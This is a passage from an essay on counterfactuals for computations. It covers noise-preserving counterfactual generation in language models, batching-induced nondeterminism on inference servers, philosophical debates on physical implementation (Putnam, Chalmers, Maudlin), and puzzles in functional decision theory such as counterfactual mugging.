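Chatzi and colleagues keep the noise by storing the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. They point out that reusing the seed would not be enough. If someone changes the fifth token of an answer and lets the model continue from there, a generator restarted from its seed would generate the sixth token with the random numbers originally used for the first.

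Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text with no record of the noise used to generate it. Their algorithm samples noise values that would have led the original model to produce that text, which is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. They then feed these values to a changed model. Chatzi and colleagues instead change the prompt or a token in the answer.

Changing a token in the answer is an intervention like holding register X at 1 in the two-line program. Given the prompt and the noise, the program provably returns "blue" at that step, and someone overrides it with "purple". At every later step, though, "purple" is just part of a different input to the network.

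### A vocabulary of two tokens

An example with two tokens shows how keeping the noise differs from running the model again with new noise. Under x, token 1 has probability 0.6 and token 2 has 0.4. Under x*, each has probability 0.5. The model received x and returned token 1. How likely is it that the model would have returned token 1 on x*?

A fresh run on x* gives 0.5. With the Gumbel noise kept, the calculation is as follows. Under x, the sampler returns token 1 when

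log 0.6 + g₁ > log 0.4 + g₂, that is, when g₂ − g₁ < log 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Under x* the two logarithms are equal, so the model returns token 1 when g₂ − g₁ < 0. The difference between two independent Gumbel values is below d with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 0.6 for d = 0.405 (the original prompt) and 0.5 for d = 0 (x*). Token 1 came out under the original prompt, so the difference was below 0.405. Any difference below 0 is also below 0.405, so the probability that it was below 0, given this observation, is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

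That figure applies when we know only which token came out. If the noise was also stored, we can determine which token the sampler would have returned on x*. For example, if g₂ − g₁ was 0.2, it would have returned token 2.

Suppose someone runs the model 1,000 times on x, and about 600 runs return token 1 while the other 400 return token 2. With the noise kept, about 500 of the 600 would also have returned token 1 on x*, and the other 100 would have switched to token 2. All 400 runs that returned token 2 would have returned it again. The total on x* is about 500 of each token, the same as in 1,000 fresh runs. The two methods therefore give the same output probabilities on x* and differ only in which of the runs on x would have come out differently. The model's outputs can't settle which runs those are, because nobody sees the same run under both prompts.

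The probabilities for each prompt also don't determine what a run would have returned on the other prompt. Suppose an odd sampler returns token 1 on x when u is below 0.6, and on x* when u is 0.5 or above. It has the same probabilities as the others for each prompt, but a run that returned token 1 on x would have returned it on x* only if u was between 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of that is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. For any sampler with the right probabilities in this example, the chance is between 1/6 and 5/6, and the Gumbel sampler is at the upper limit. Some other probabilities allow any value from 0 to 1. Beckers constructs such a case. If token 1 has probability 0.3 under x and 0.5 under x*, one sampler makes it certain that a run with token 1 on x would have had token 1 on x*, and another makes it impossible.

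Ravfogel and colleagues accept that a choice is needed here. They justify theirs with a model of decision-making that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If a language model's sampler works this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for every token, only Gumbel noise gives each token the probability the model assigns it. They describe this justification as mainly an appeal to precedent, which seems fair, since a language model's sampler need not resemble Thurstone's account of human choice.

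### Captains, incomes and the Louvre

Chatzi and colleagues tried their method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one demonstration, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for the Golden Isle, finds it and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words, and the island offered eternal youth. With the original noise, the new story matched the first word for word through the next sentence and into the one after, then moved to a happy ending in which Maeve wishes her lost love back to life. Deleting the word "trusty" from "her trusty ship" changed only the last few words.

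They then tested this on answers to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. In each answer, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, each time regenerating everything after the replacement. They compared the old and new endings by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. For both models and at all the temperatures they tried, the new endings were closer to the originals when they reused the noise than when they drew fresh noise. In another test on Llama, reusing the noise with the standard sampler, which divides the interval from 0 to 1, also gave closer endings than fresh noise did, though not as close as the Gumbel sampler. Part of the similarity therefore comes from reusing noise at all, and part from counterfactual stability.

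Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, such as the top k or the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. Stability is then no longer guaranteed, but Chatzi and colleagues found that endings were still closer when they kept the same noise.

To test for bias in their last experiment, they asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people. The models did not always supply 50, and the researchers removed Llama's records with zero income, which left 114 records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex or race in the record and regenerated what came after it with the same noise. In Llama's records, most men would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income had they been men. The men and women Llama originally generated had identical median incomes, so comparing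 those medians would have missed the difference. In Ministral's records, Asian Americans would have moved from science and engineering towards the humanities had they been Black.

As with the 1,000 runs above, regenerating each record many times with fresh noise would give the same average effect as reusing the stored noise. Reusing the noise takes much less computation, because a single rerun gives a matched pair for each person. The finding about "most men", however, depends on how individual records pair up, and another sampler with the same probabilities could pair them differently.

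Ravfogel and colleagues measured the side effects of editing a model by keeping the noise fixed. They used an existing technique called MEMIT to change a fact stored in GPT2-XL, placing the Louvre in Rome in one version and making koalas native to New Zealand in another. They also steered models towards honesty or a different gender by shifting their internal activity, and compared the original LLaMA3-8b with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. For each pair, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The algorithm then computed what the changed model would have written with the same noise.

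Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre, koalas, honesty or gender, so a perfectly targeted change would have left them unchanged. The two MEMIT edits came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15%. But a large edit distance may come from a single small side effect, because even a tiny change to a probability can switch an early token, and the model then continues a different text.

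They also looked at 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Some versions changed more than the city. One replaced Bernard le Gendre establishing the Louvre in Paris in 1308 with Pope Hadrian establishing it in Rome in 1108.

Runs with fresh noise probably could not replace runs that keep the original noise in this experiment. Even an unedited model would usually write a different continuation the second time, so a difference between two texts would be weak evidence of the edit's effect. With the noise kept, an edit that changed no probabilities would reproduce the text exactly.

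### Beckers's case for a fresh run

Beckers argues that the simple semantics is right for sampled models too. He starts from two readings of what a language model is. On the literal reading, the model includes everything on the machine that affects the answer, even the pseudo-random generator and its seed. This model is deterministic, and Pearl's method applies to it. On the idealised reading, the model is a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt, and drawing a token is a truly random event, however the machine simulates it.

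He prefers the idealised reading. Suppose the sampler uses the time of day as its seed, and the model answered y to x on a Tuesday. On the literal reading, "what would it have answered to x*?" and "what would it have answered to x* if it had been Wednesday?" can have different answers, although the day has nothing to do with either prompt. For the same reason, researchers who study programs that use random numbers usually treat the probabilities as basic and ignore how the computer generates the numbers.

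To get counterfactuals from the idealised reading, Beckers uses causal models in which a variable's direct causes fix only its probabilities. Given an actual run, the same causes with the same values would have had the same result, but if any of them had been different, the run gives no information and the original probabilities apply. In a language model, every token depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt changes the causes of every token in the answer. Beckers proves that the counterfactual probabilities for a changed prompt x* are therefore just the model's ordinary probabilities on x*. He adds that the two sets of probabilities still mean different things, since one concerns what might have happened and the other what does happen.

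He objects that the Gumbel method fits neither reading. Taking the model literally would mean using its own sampler, but Chatzi and colleagues install a new one and treat the result as the same model. If the model is instead taken as an idealised set of probabilities, there is no reason to represent it as a deterministic system. The method also needs access to the sampler, which users of most commercial models don't have, while anyone can rerun a model.

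Beckers also thinks that staying close to the actual answer is sometimes the wrong aim. To explain an answer, people often look for a small change to the prompt that would have changed the answer a lot. A method that favours similar answers makes such changes harder to find. Chatzi and colleagues themselves cite Haugh and Singal's argument that counterfactual stability needs a separate justification in each application, and that it sometimes permits the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

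### What keeping the noise is good for

The example about Tuesday is weaker than it looks. Ordinary counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the supposed change would not have affected. If the prompt had been different, it would still have been Tuesday, so the question people ask has a definite answer on the literal reading. Supposing a different day as well could change the answer, but this is no more surprising than that a coin tossed a second later could land differently. Someone who keeps the random numbers while changing the prompt treats them the way the friend in the betting example treated the coin's fall.

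The simple semantics also produces an awkward jump in probability when the prompt barely changes. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and picks 1. Beckers accepts that, given the same prompt on that occasion, it would certainly have picked 1. Adding a space to the prompt, without changing any of the probabilities, lowers the chance that it would have picked 1 to one in a thousand. If the noise is kept, the chance stays at 100%.

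A revised version of Beckers's paper, which draws on work from 2026, describes a way to get counterfactual stability without Gumbel noise. The method excludes every token that stability rules out, then rescales the model's ordinary probabilities on x* over the remaining tokens. Beckers regards this as an optional bias that suits some purposes, with the simple semantics as the unbiased default. The method works with any sampler and avoids what he considers an unmotivated feature of the Gumbel method. In an example he takes from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, three outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the actual prompt, and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under the alternative, and the middle output was sampled. The Gumbel method gives the other two probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 under the alternative prompt, instead of the model's own 0.4 and 0.6, and Beckers says that nothing in the observation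 justifies the shift. Within the Gumbel model, however, the fact that the middle output was sampled means that neither of the others can have had exceptionally high noise, so the more probable of the two is more likely than usual to be sampled under the alternative prompt. Whether that counts as evidence depends on whether the sampler really used Gumbel noise.

In the two-token example, Beckers's replacement gives token 1 a probability of 0.5, the same as a fresh run. Stability doesn't rule out token 2, because its probability rose while token 1's fell, so both tokens remain possible. The next table compares the probabilities of token 1 under x*.

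| Method | If token 1 came out on x | If token 2 came out on x | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gumbel noise kept | 0.83 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Beckers's stable version | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the counterfactual answers no longer average out to what the model actually does on x*. That seems a serious drawback, because claims about what each of 1,000 runs would have returned should add up to something the model could be expected to return. The stable version also has its own jump. If x* gave token 1 a probability of 0.61, the stable version would give a probability of 1 that token 1 would have come out again, but if x* gave it 0.59, the stable version would give 0.59. The Gumbel method gives 1 and 0.98 in these two cases.

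Much of the dispute goes away once we specify whether the question is about the model or a particular run. To know how a model treats x*, we need only its probabilities, which fresh runs supply. A question about one run has a factual answer if the run's sampler and random numbers were recorded, and we can find it the same way we work out what the traffic program would have returned on green. If the run used a Gumbel sampler, its saved Gumbel noise gives that answer. If the noise was reconstructed afterwards and the original sampler may have worked differently, the result is one of many possible pairings between runs. That pairing may still be useful, as in the work on side effects, but it is too strong to say that the model "would have" produced the paired output.

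### Other people's requests

A commercial model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. A common explanation is that computers round their sums, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference that small can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

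But rounding alone doesn't explain why the order varies from one run to the next. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the machine splits up its long sums. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the main reason is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give a user different results in different batches.

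So the other requests that reach the server at about the same time are also an input to the program, and the user neither chooses nor sees them. At temperature 0, the prompt and the batch together determine the answer. Beckers allows for this when he says that temperature 0 makes a model deterministic "at least approximately". Sending x* to the server tomorrow shows what the model returns in tomorrow's batch, but the original question was what it would have returned in the earlier one.

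When we change the prompt, it makes more sense to hold fixed what the other users sent and when they sent it than to hold that batch fixed, since none of their requests depended on this user's prompt. The batch could still change, because a longer prompt may take longer to process and so share the machine with different requests. In practice only the company could carry this out, and it would need very detailed logs.

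Batches are one of several unlisted inputs. *Vosti* (2026) lists others that can vary between runs, such as how the server divides a long prompt into pieces and whether it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines that reuse by sending each request alone, so that other users' requests can't affect the result. Reuse matters because it changes how many of the prompt's tokens the machine processes at once. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores varied by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

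Engineers can remove the dependence on other users' requests. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the routines that add up long sums so that they work in the same way whatever the size of the batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on that work for SGLang, a program that serves language models. Determinism can slow a server considerably. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a deterministic answer to ten that did not slowed the whole batch by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the computations to control their size. It reports the same tokens each time whatever else is in the batch, at speeds 15–324% higher than with the rewritten routines. On a server like that, a user who wants to know what the model would have answered to x* at temperature 0 can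 send x* at any time, and other people's requests won't affect the answer.

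## A physical machine and the inputs it never received

If we send x* to a server tomorrow, its answer shows what it would have answered today only if the server computes the same function on both days. Mathematics can't guarantee that, and it can't guarantee that the grey box at a particular junction computes the traffic program's function. One run on red is poor evidence that the box does, because a box that shows "stop" whatever it receives would have behaved identically. If the real box received only red, what makes it true that it would have returned "go" on green?

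The obvious answer, that the box is running the traffic program, depends on what makes a physical object run one program and not another, which is hard to say. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a common understanding of what it means to run a program, a rock runs every program.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. The table fully specifies the simplest kind, which has no inputs. A physical object is commonly said to implement the automaton if we can match the object's states to the automaton's states so that the object always moves to the state given in the table.

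Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* how Putnam finds such a match for any object. The argument assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. If we watch a rock for six minutes, we can call the collection of all the exact states it passes through in the first minute r1, the collection for the second minute r2, and so on. No two of these collections overlap. Two automata with three states each serve as examples. One cycles from A to B to C and back to A, while the other goes from A to B to C and stays there.

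| Minute | The rock | Cycling automaton | Stopping automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | A |
| 2 | r2 | B | B |
| 3 | r3 | C | C |
| 4 | r4 | A | C |
| 5 | r5 | B | C |
| 6 | r6 | C | C |

For the cycling automaton, we let A stand for the physical state "r1 or r4", B for "r2 or r5", and C for "r3 or r6". Over the six minutes, the rock goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, as the table requires. For the stopping automaton, we let A stand for r1, B for r2, and C for "r3, r4, r5 or r6", so the rock implements that automaton too during the same six minutes. The recipe works for any automaton without inputs and for a run of any length. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that one could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

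Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude "r1 or r4", so he doesn't rely on the objection that it isn't a real physical state. He also rejects the complaint that the states change their meaning over time, because r1 is a fixed set of physical conditions and we used the clock only to identify it.

### Transitions that did not happen

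Chalmers objects instead to the kind of conditional that Putnam's match satisfies. "Whenever the rock was in A, it went to B" is true of those six minutes, but only as a material conditional. Implementation, he argues, requires that if the system were in A, however it got there, it would go to B. The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it made, because if someone had kicked it in the second minute, it would have gone into some other state. Putnam tried to show that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but his proof uses information about what the surroundings did in that next minute.

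The match between the rock and the automaton also fails for transitions the rock never made. Suppose the cycling automaton has a fourth state, D, which leads to A but which no run starting from A ever reaches. The match assigns no physical state to D, so "whenever the rock is in D, it goes to A" is vacuously true as a material conditional. Putnam has matched the rock only to one run of the automaton, called a trace, which leaves out the transition from D to A. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. A trace contains no information about inputs that didn't arrive.

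Putnam had anticipated an objection about counterfactuals, and replied that they depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his conditionals need no measure of similarity. Like a law of nature, they require the system to go from A to B in all, or perhaps most, situations where it is in A. That makes them strict conditionals, so the problem of the power failure applies to them too. No machine makes the right transition in every situation, since someone could always hit it with a hammer. Chalmers allows extraordinary circumstances to be excluded, but he doesn't say which circumstances those are.

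He then shows that even these stronger conditionals are easy to satisfy. The object needs only a clock, meaning any part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone puts it. With the dial at 1, let the clock readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on stand for A, B, C, A and so on. With the dial at 2, let reading 1 stand for D, and let the readings after it stand for A, B, C and so on. Even if the dial is actually at 1, it is true that if the object had been in D, it would have gone to A, because the clock would have moved from 1 to 2 with the dial at 2. If the clock never runs out of readings, an object like this implements every automaton without inputs.

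Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to be of interest. Once an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on the input as well as the present state. The clock and dial don't implement an automaton of this kind, because they advance in the same way whatever the input. Searle's wall doesn't either, since nothing guarantees that it would have gone into the right state if the user had typed a different letter. The box at the junction meets the requirement only if it would show "stop" if it received red and "go" if it received green.

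A device can also satisfy this definition through a trick. Suppose a device gives the right output for every possible series of inputs, and we add a dial and a memory that lists every input so far. Each list is a different physical state, so we can label it with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Under the definition, the device then implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In Chalmers's example, one automaton returns 0 for every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then returns 0 either way. A device that always returns 0 and keeps a list of its inputs counts as implementing the prime-tester.

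This is a problem for anyone who cares how a device gets its answers. But it doesn't affect input counterfactuals, because the trick works only if the device would give the right outputs for inputs it never receives. The trick leaves open which of two program texts the device is running, but both compute the same function. On the number 91, for example, both automata return 0, and so would the device.

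### Dividing the machine into parts

To exclude the device with the list, Chalmers replaces single states with rows of components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. Each component has to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system's transitions have to follow the automaton's rules for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur.

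An automaton with two components shows how that blocks the trick. Each component is 0 or 1, and they swap values at every step. Suppose each region of the device merely keeps its own list. The first component should become 1 if the components start at 0 and 1, but stay at 0 if both start at 0. The first region does the same thing in both cases, since its list includes nothing about the second region, and one physical state can't stand for both 1 and 0.

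A false implementation could still meet Chalmers's definition if every region recorded the previous state of all the regions. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the device would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that meets his definition for a complex automaton has the right causal structure. He still thinks a correct definition should exclude this device, perhaps by requiring the same mechanism to underlie each transition, but he leaves the details open. His definition may also exclude too much, because computers with virtual memory move values between physical locations, so a value has no fixed region.

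Under this definition, whether a device runs a program depends partly on what it would do on other inputs. It would therefore be circular to say that a claim about those inputs is true because the device runs the program. We can work out the answer for green from the program's text, but that answer is true of the box because of how somebody built it and how matter behaves.

### Machinery that never moves

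An account of the box's construction has to include parts that did nothing during the run. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) describes a machine that illustrates this. He designed it for an argument about consciousness, but it also shows the difference between what a device does and what it would have done on another input.

He begins with Klara, a clockwork computer that stores each bit in a water trough, full for 1 and empty for 0. Given some starting pattern of full and empty troughs, Klara visits them in a certain order and fills or drains some of them. Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, around that one pattern:

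1. Put the troughs in a row, in the order in which Klara would visit them. If Klara would visit a trough twice, use two troughs joined by a pipe, so that their levels match.
2. Build an arm that travels along the row once, filling and draining the troughs that Klara would have filled and drained. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain.
3. Put a float in each trough, and latch it at the level the water should have when the arm gets there. The arm releases the latch as it arrives. If the level is as expected, the float stays still.
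4. Beside each trough put a copy of Klara, stopped in the state that Klara would have reached at that step by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects the block to the float.

On the chosen pattern, the arm travels along the row and no float moves. If the pattern had a different water level in one of those troughs, the float there would rise or fall and pull out the block. That copy of Klara would then take over, and another chain would stop the arm. One further copy is in place to continue after the arm reaches the end. So whatever the starting pattern, Olympia does to the troughs what Klara would have done, even though only the arm and the latches move on the chosen pattern.

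Maudlin then makes two small changes. In one, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the stationary gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. In the other, he lets the chains rust until they are too weak to pull out a block.

| Olympia | On the chosen pattern | On a pattern that would move a float |
|---|---|---|
| As built | The arm completes the row | A copy of Klara takes over |
| With metal between the gears | The arm completes the row | The copy jams |
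| With rusted chains | The arm completes the row | The chain breaks and no copy starts |

The middle column doesn't change, but the input counterfactuals in the last column do. A record of every movement in the run would be the same for all three machines, so it couldn't show what Olympia would have done on another pattern. Maudlin makes the same point with a pinball table, an example he owes to Kevin Kelly. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, its path stays the same, but removing them would change the path of a ball launched towards them. Maudlin writes that counterfactuals "supervene on the entire physical state of the system", meaning that they can't differ unless something in that state differs.

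An ordinary computer can also have a broken connection in the part of its circuit that handles green, and the fault makes no difference during a run on red. An investigator using soid could prove what the driving program's code would do with another turn signal, but not that the car's computer would have executed the code correctly. Testing the computer on green tomorrow would not by itself show what it would have done on green today, because the connection could break or be repaired overnight.

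### Replies to Maudlin

One could reply that the three Olympias do differ in what they are physically doing, because they differ in what they would have done. Maudlin finds this reply too easy. A physicist would explain the pinball's path in the same way with or without the distant pins, and we can't count every convenient difference as a difference in the process.

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. She is disputing his conclusion about consciousness, but the distinction also applies here. The idle copies of Klara affect whether Olympia can carry out the whole algorithm, but not the steps it takes on the chosen pattern.

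One could also deny that Olympia runs Klara's program at all. Olympia counts as being in one of Klara's states if a working copy of Klara is in that state, or else if the arm is passing the corresponding trough. Chalmers's suggested requirement of a uniform mechanism might well exclude this combination of two mechanisms. But even if Olympia isn't running the program, given another pattern it would still have treated the troughs as Klara would have. As with the device that lists its inputs, the dispute is about the process and doesn't affect the input counterfactuals.

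The piece of metal is a harder case for Chalmers's definition. Olympia no longer implements the program if the metal is part of the machine, but still does if the metal is an extraordinary circumstance of the kind he would set aside, like the hammer. Physics doesn't determine where a machine ends and its circumstances begin, but it does determine that a different pattern would have jammed the gears that afternoon, with the metal in place. We therefore have better grounds for a claim about what this device would have done then than for a claim about which program it was running.

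### Two calculators

That difference matters to functional decision theory, according to which an agent should ask what would follow if the function it computes had a different output. Levinstein and Soares present the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they treat all physical implementations of one function as having identical results, even counterfactually. To apply the theory, we need to know which physical processes implement the same function.

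MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there may be no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical machine is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't.

| Keys pressed | Ordinary display | Foreign display | Foreign display if "–" means negative | Foreign display if "–" means positive |
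|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | –5 | minus five | five |
| 2 – 6 | –4 | 4 | four | minus four |

If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. But if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes and no deeper fact that decides between the interpretations. Whether a predictor has run "the same algorithm" as an agent would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read symbols, and so would the theory's advice.

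Suppose a circuit has two input wires and one output wire, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, the circuit returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If high voltage means 0, it returns 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "or". Chalmers's conditionals hold on both readings. He accepts that one system can implement many automata, but maintains that whether it implements a given one is an objective matter. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, even allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* (2022) treats this as the problem of singling out a computation, and discusses what a physical solution would look like.

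This is only a limited problem for input counterfactuals. "If one wire had been high and the other low, the output would have been low" is true whether high means 1 or 0. "If it had received 1 and 0, it would have returned 0" is true if high means 1 and false if high means 0, because the sentence describes different events on the two readings. Similarly, anyone can predict what the foreign calculator would have displayed for 2 + 3 without knowing what the minus sign means there. Once we say which physical events count as which inputs and outputs, the physical facts determine the rest. Putnam accepted that we can't match inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, and that our purposes restrict the choice.

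Functional decision theory needs more than this, because it has to say which other objects in the world would change along with the agent's output. One reply is that both calculators contain the same adding mechanism, and the foreign one reverses the sign afterwards. If 2 + 3 were 6, the ordinary calculator would show 6 and the foreign one –6, whatever people there mean by the sign. On this view, the two outputs must depend on the same piece of arithmetic, but the calculators needn't run the same algorithm. Soares (2022) gives an example of this looser kind in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*. One person checks on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331, and another later uses a different calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, which is a different question with a connected answer.

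The reply works well for the calculators, whose insides are nearly identical. It is less convincing in general, because calling the shared mechanism an adder already interprets it. MacAskill expects his problem to affect any account of when one process's output depends on another's in this way. He adds that if nearly everything implements many algorithms, these dependencies could spread absurdly far. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, and supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then require supposing a different economy.

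MacAskill cites Abram Demski's comments on a draft, and Demski replies further in the discussion below the essay. He agrees that a satisfactory account must not let the economy change, and calls the lack of an account a big challenge. But he thinks some indeterminacy is tolerable. Bayesians already accept that nothing objective fixes the probabilities an agent should use to describe a decision problem, and the connections between outputs could be subjective in the same way. He concedes that less indeterminacy is still better. He also thinks he needs facts about which computations are happening for other purposes, such as reasoning about which of several similar observers he is. This need gives him a reason to look for such facts, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

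People could agree on which function a device computes and still face a difficulty that Schwarz (2018) raises in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose they agree that it computes addition. If it returned 6 for 2 + 3, would it still return 5 for 3 + 2? Schwarz asks the same about an agent's function. If we suppose that its output for one decision problem is different, can we hold fixed its output for another? If we can't, he points out, functional decision theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

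## Inputs an agent does not see, and inputs it could not see

An agent's payoff on the input it receives can depend on what its program would return on an input that never arrives. Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on tails, and if so gives the agent $10,000. The agent hears the rules only after the toss, so it can't bind itself beforehand with a contract.

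A program that pays on tails gains, on average,

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

while one that refuses gains nothing. Before the toss, paying is much the better policy (a policy being a function from everything an agent might observe to what it would do). After tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nesov asks whether an agent that hands over the money at that point is really winning. One commenter who thinks so imagines Omega announcing, after heads, that the agent has missed out on $10,000 because it would have refused. That agent would wish it were the sort that pays. Another answers that the coin has already landed, and that in a game without repeats the $100 never comes back.

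Both commenters assume that Omega can decide whether to pay the $10,000 when the coin lands heads. Suppose it has landed heads and everyone knows it. Nobody will ask the agent for $100, but to make its decision Omega must still, in Nesov's words, "compute the counterfactual truth". What does it compute?

### Three ways to write "it would pay on tails"

One candidate reading of "the agent would pay on tails" is the material conditional "tails implies pay", which is true simply because the coin landed heads. If Omega relied on it, every agent would get $10,000, including one whose program contains an instruction to refuse on tails.

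Another candidate is the conditional probability of paying given tails. By the usual definition, this is the probability of "tails and pay" divided by the probability of tails. Once heads is certain, both of those probabilities are zero, so the conditional probability is undefined.

The remaining candidate is the equation A(tails) = pay. Omega can check it by reading the text of A or by running A on "tails", and whether it is true doesn't depend on how the coin fell.

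| After the coin lands heads | If A's text pays on tails | If A's text refuses on tails |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails implies pay" | true | true |
| Probability of paying given tails | undefined | undefined |
| A(tails) = pay | true | false |

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, used this comparison against Jessica Taylor in their dispute over whether an equation like signal(green) = "go" is a counterfactual. Demski says a sceptic about real counterfactuals thinks there is only a fact about how Omega happens to do its calculation, and no correct way to do it. The equation doesn't fit that view, but the material conditional and the conditional probability do, because neither can vary once tails is ruled out.

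Taylor replied that when "tails" is something the agent perceives, A(tails) = pay is a logical fact, not a logical counterfactual. She granted that Demski's argument makes sense when the observation is a logical fact, as it would be if Omega used a distant digit of pi instead of the coin. Demski accepted that this avoided his objection, though he still thought the material conditional was the wrong way to represent a policy.

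Both have a point. If Omega has the text of A, it needs only the equation, which involves no false supposition. But if Omega has to predict a person or an ageing machine, it also needs to know that the person or machine would have behaved as the function specifies, and it can't learn that from the equation.

In the same exchange, Demski suggested that a sceptic could treat conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Alan Hájek does, instead of defining it as a ratio. The probability of paying given tails could then have a value even after the coin lands heads. Something would still have to determine that value, and for a deterministic program the natural choice is whatever its code returns on the input "tails".

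### The happy dance problem

Demski's doubts about the material conditional come from *The Happy Dance Problem*, a puzzle he published in 2017, crediting the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant. An agent has a 50% chance of receiving $1,000. If the money arrives, the agent can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment would reduce the value of the outcome to $900. The dance doesn't affect whether the money arrives. Before finding out, the agent compares the policies of dancing and not dancing. The comparison should be easy, since dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 on average and not dancing is worth $500.

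Suppose the agent represents the policy of dancing as "money implies dance" and conditions on it, as if it had learned that this was true. Conditioning means discarding the outcomes that the new information excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Let the agent start out thinking that if the money came, it would dance with probability 0.1. The possible outcomes are then:

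- no money, with probability 0.5
- money and no dance, with probability 0.45
- money and a dance, with probability 0.05.

"Money implies dance" excludes only the middle outcome. The remaining outcomes have a total probability of 0.55, so the probability of money is now 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. By adopting a policy about what to do with the money, the agent has apparently made the money unlikely to come. This happens because every outcome without money satisfies the conditional vacuously and remains, while the excluded outcome accounted for most of the probability of money.

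This agent still makes the right choice because it judges dancing to be even worse than it is. In Demski's own example, the agent expects to dance with probability 0.8 and chooses wrongly.

| | Expects to dance with probability 0.1 | Expects to dance with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of money after "money implies dance" | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Apparent value of dancing | $82 | $400 |
| Chance of money after "money implies no dance" | 0.47 | 0.17 |
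| Apparent value of not dancing | $474 | $167 |

With these payoffs, an agent that gives itself more than about a 54% chance of dancing will decide to dance, and one that gives itself less will decide not to, so the agent's expectation tends to come true.

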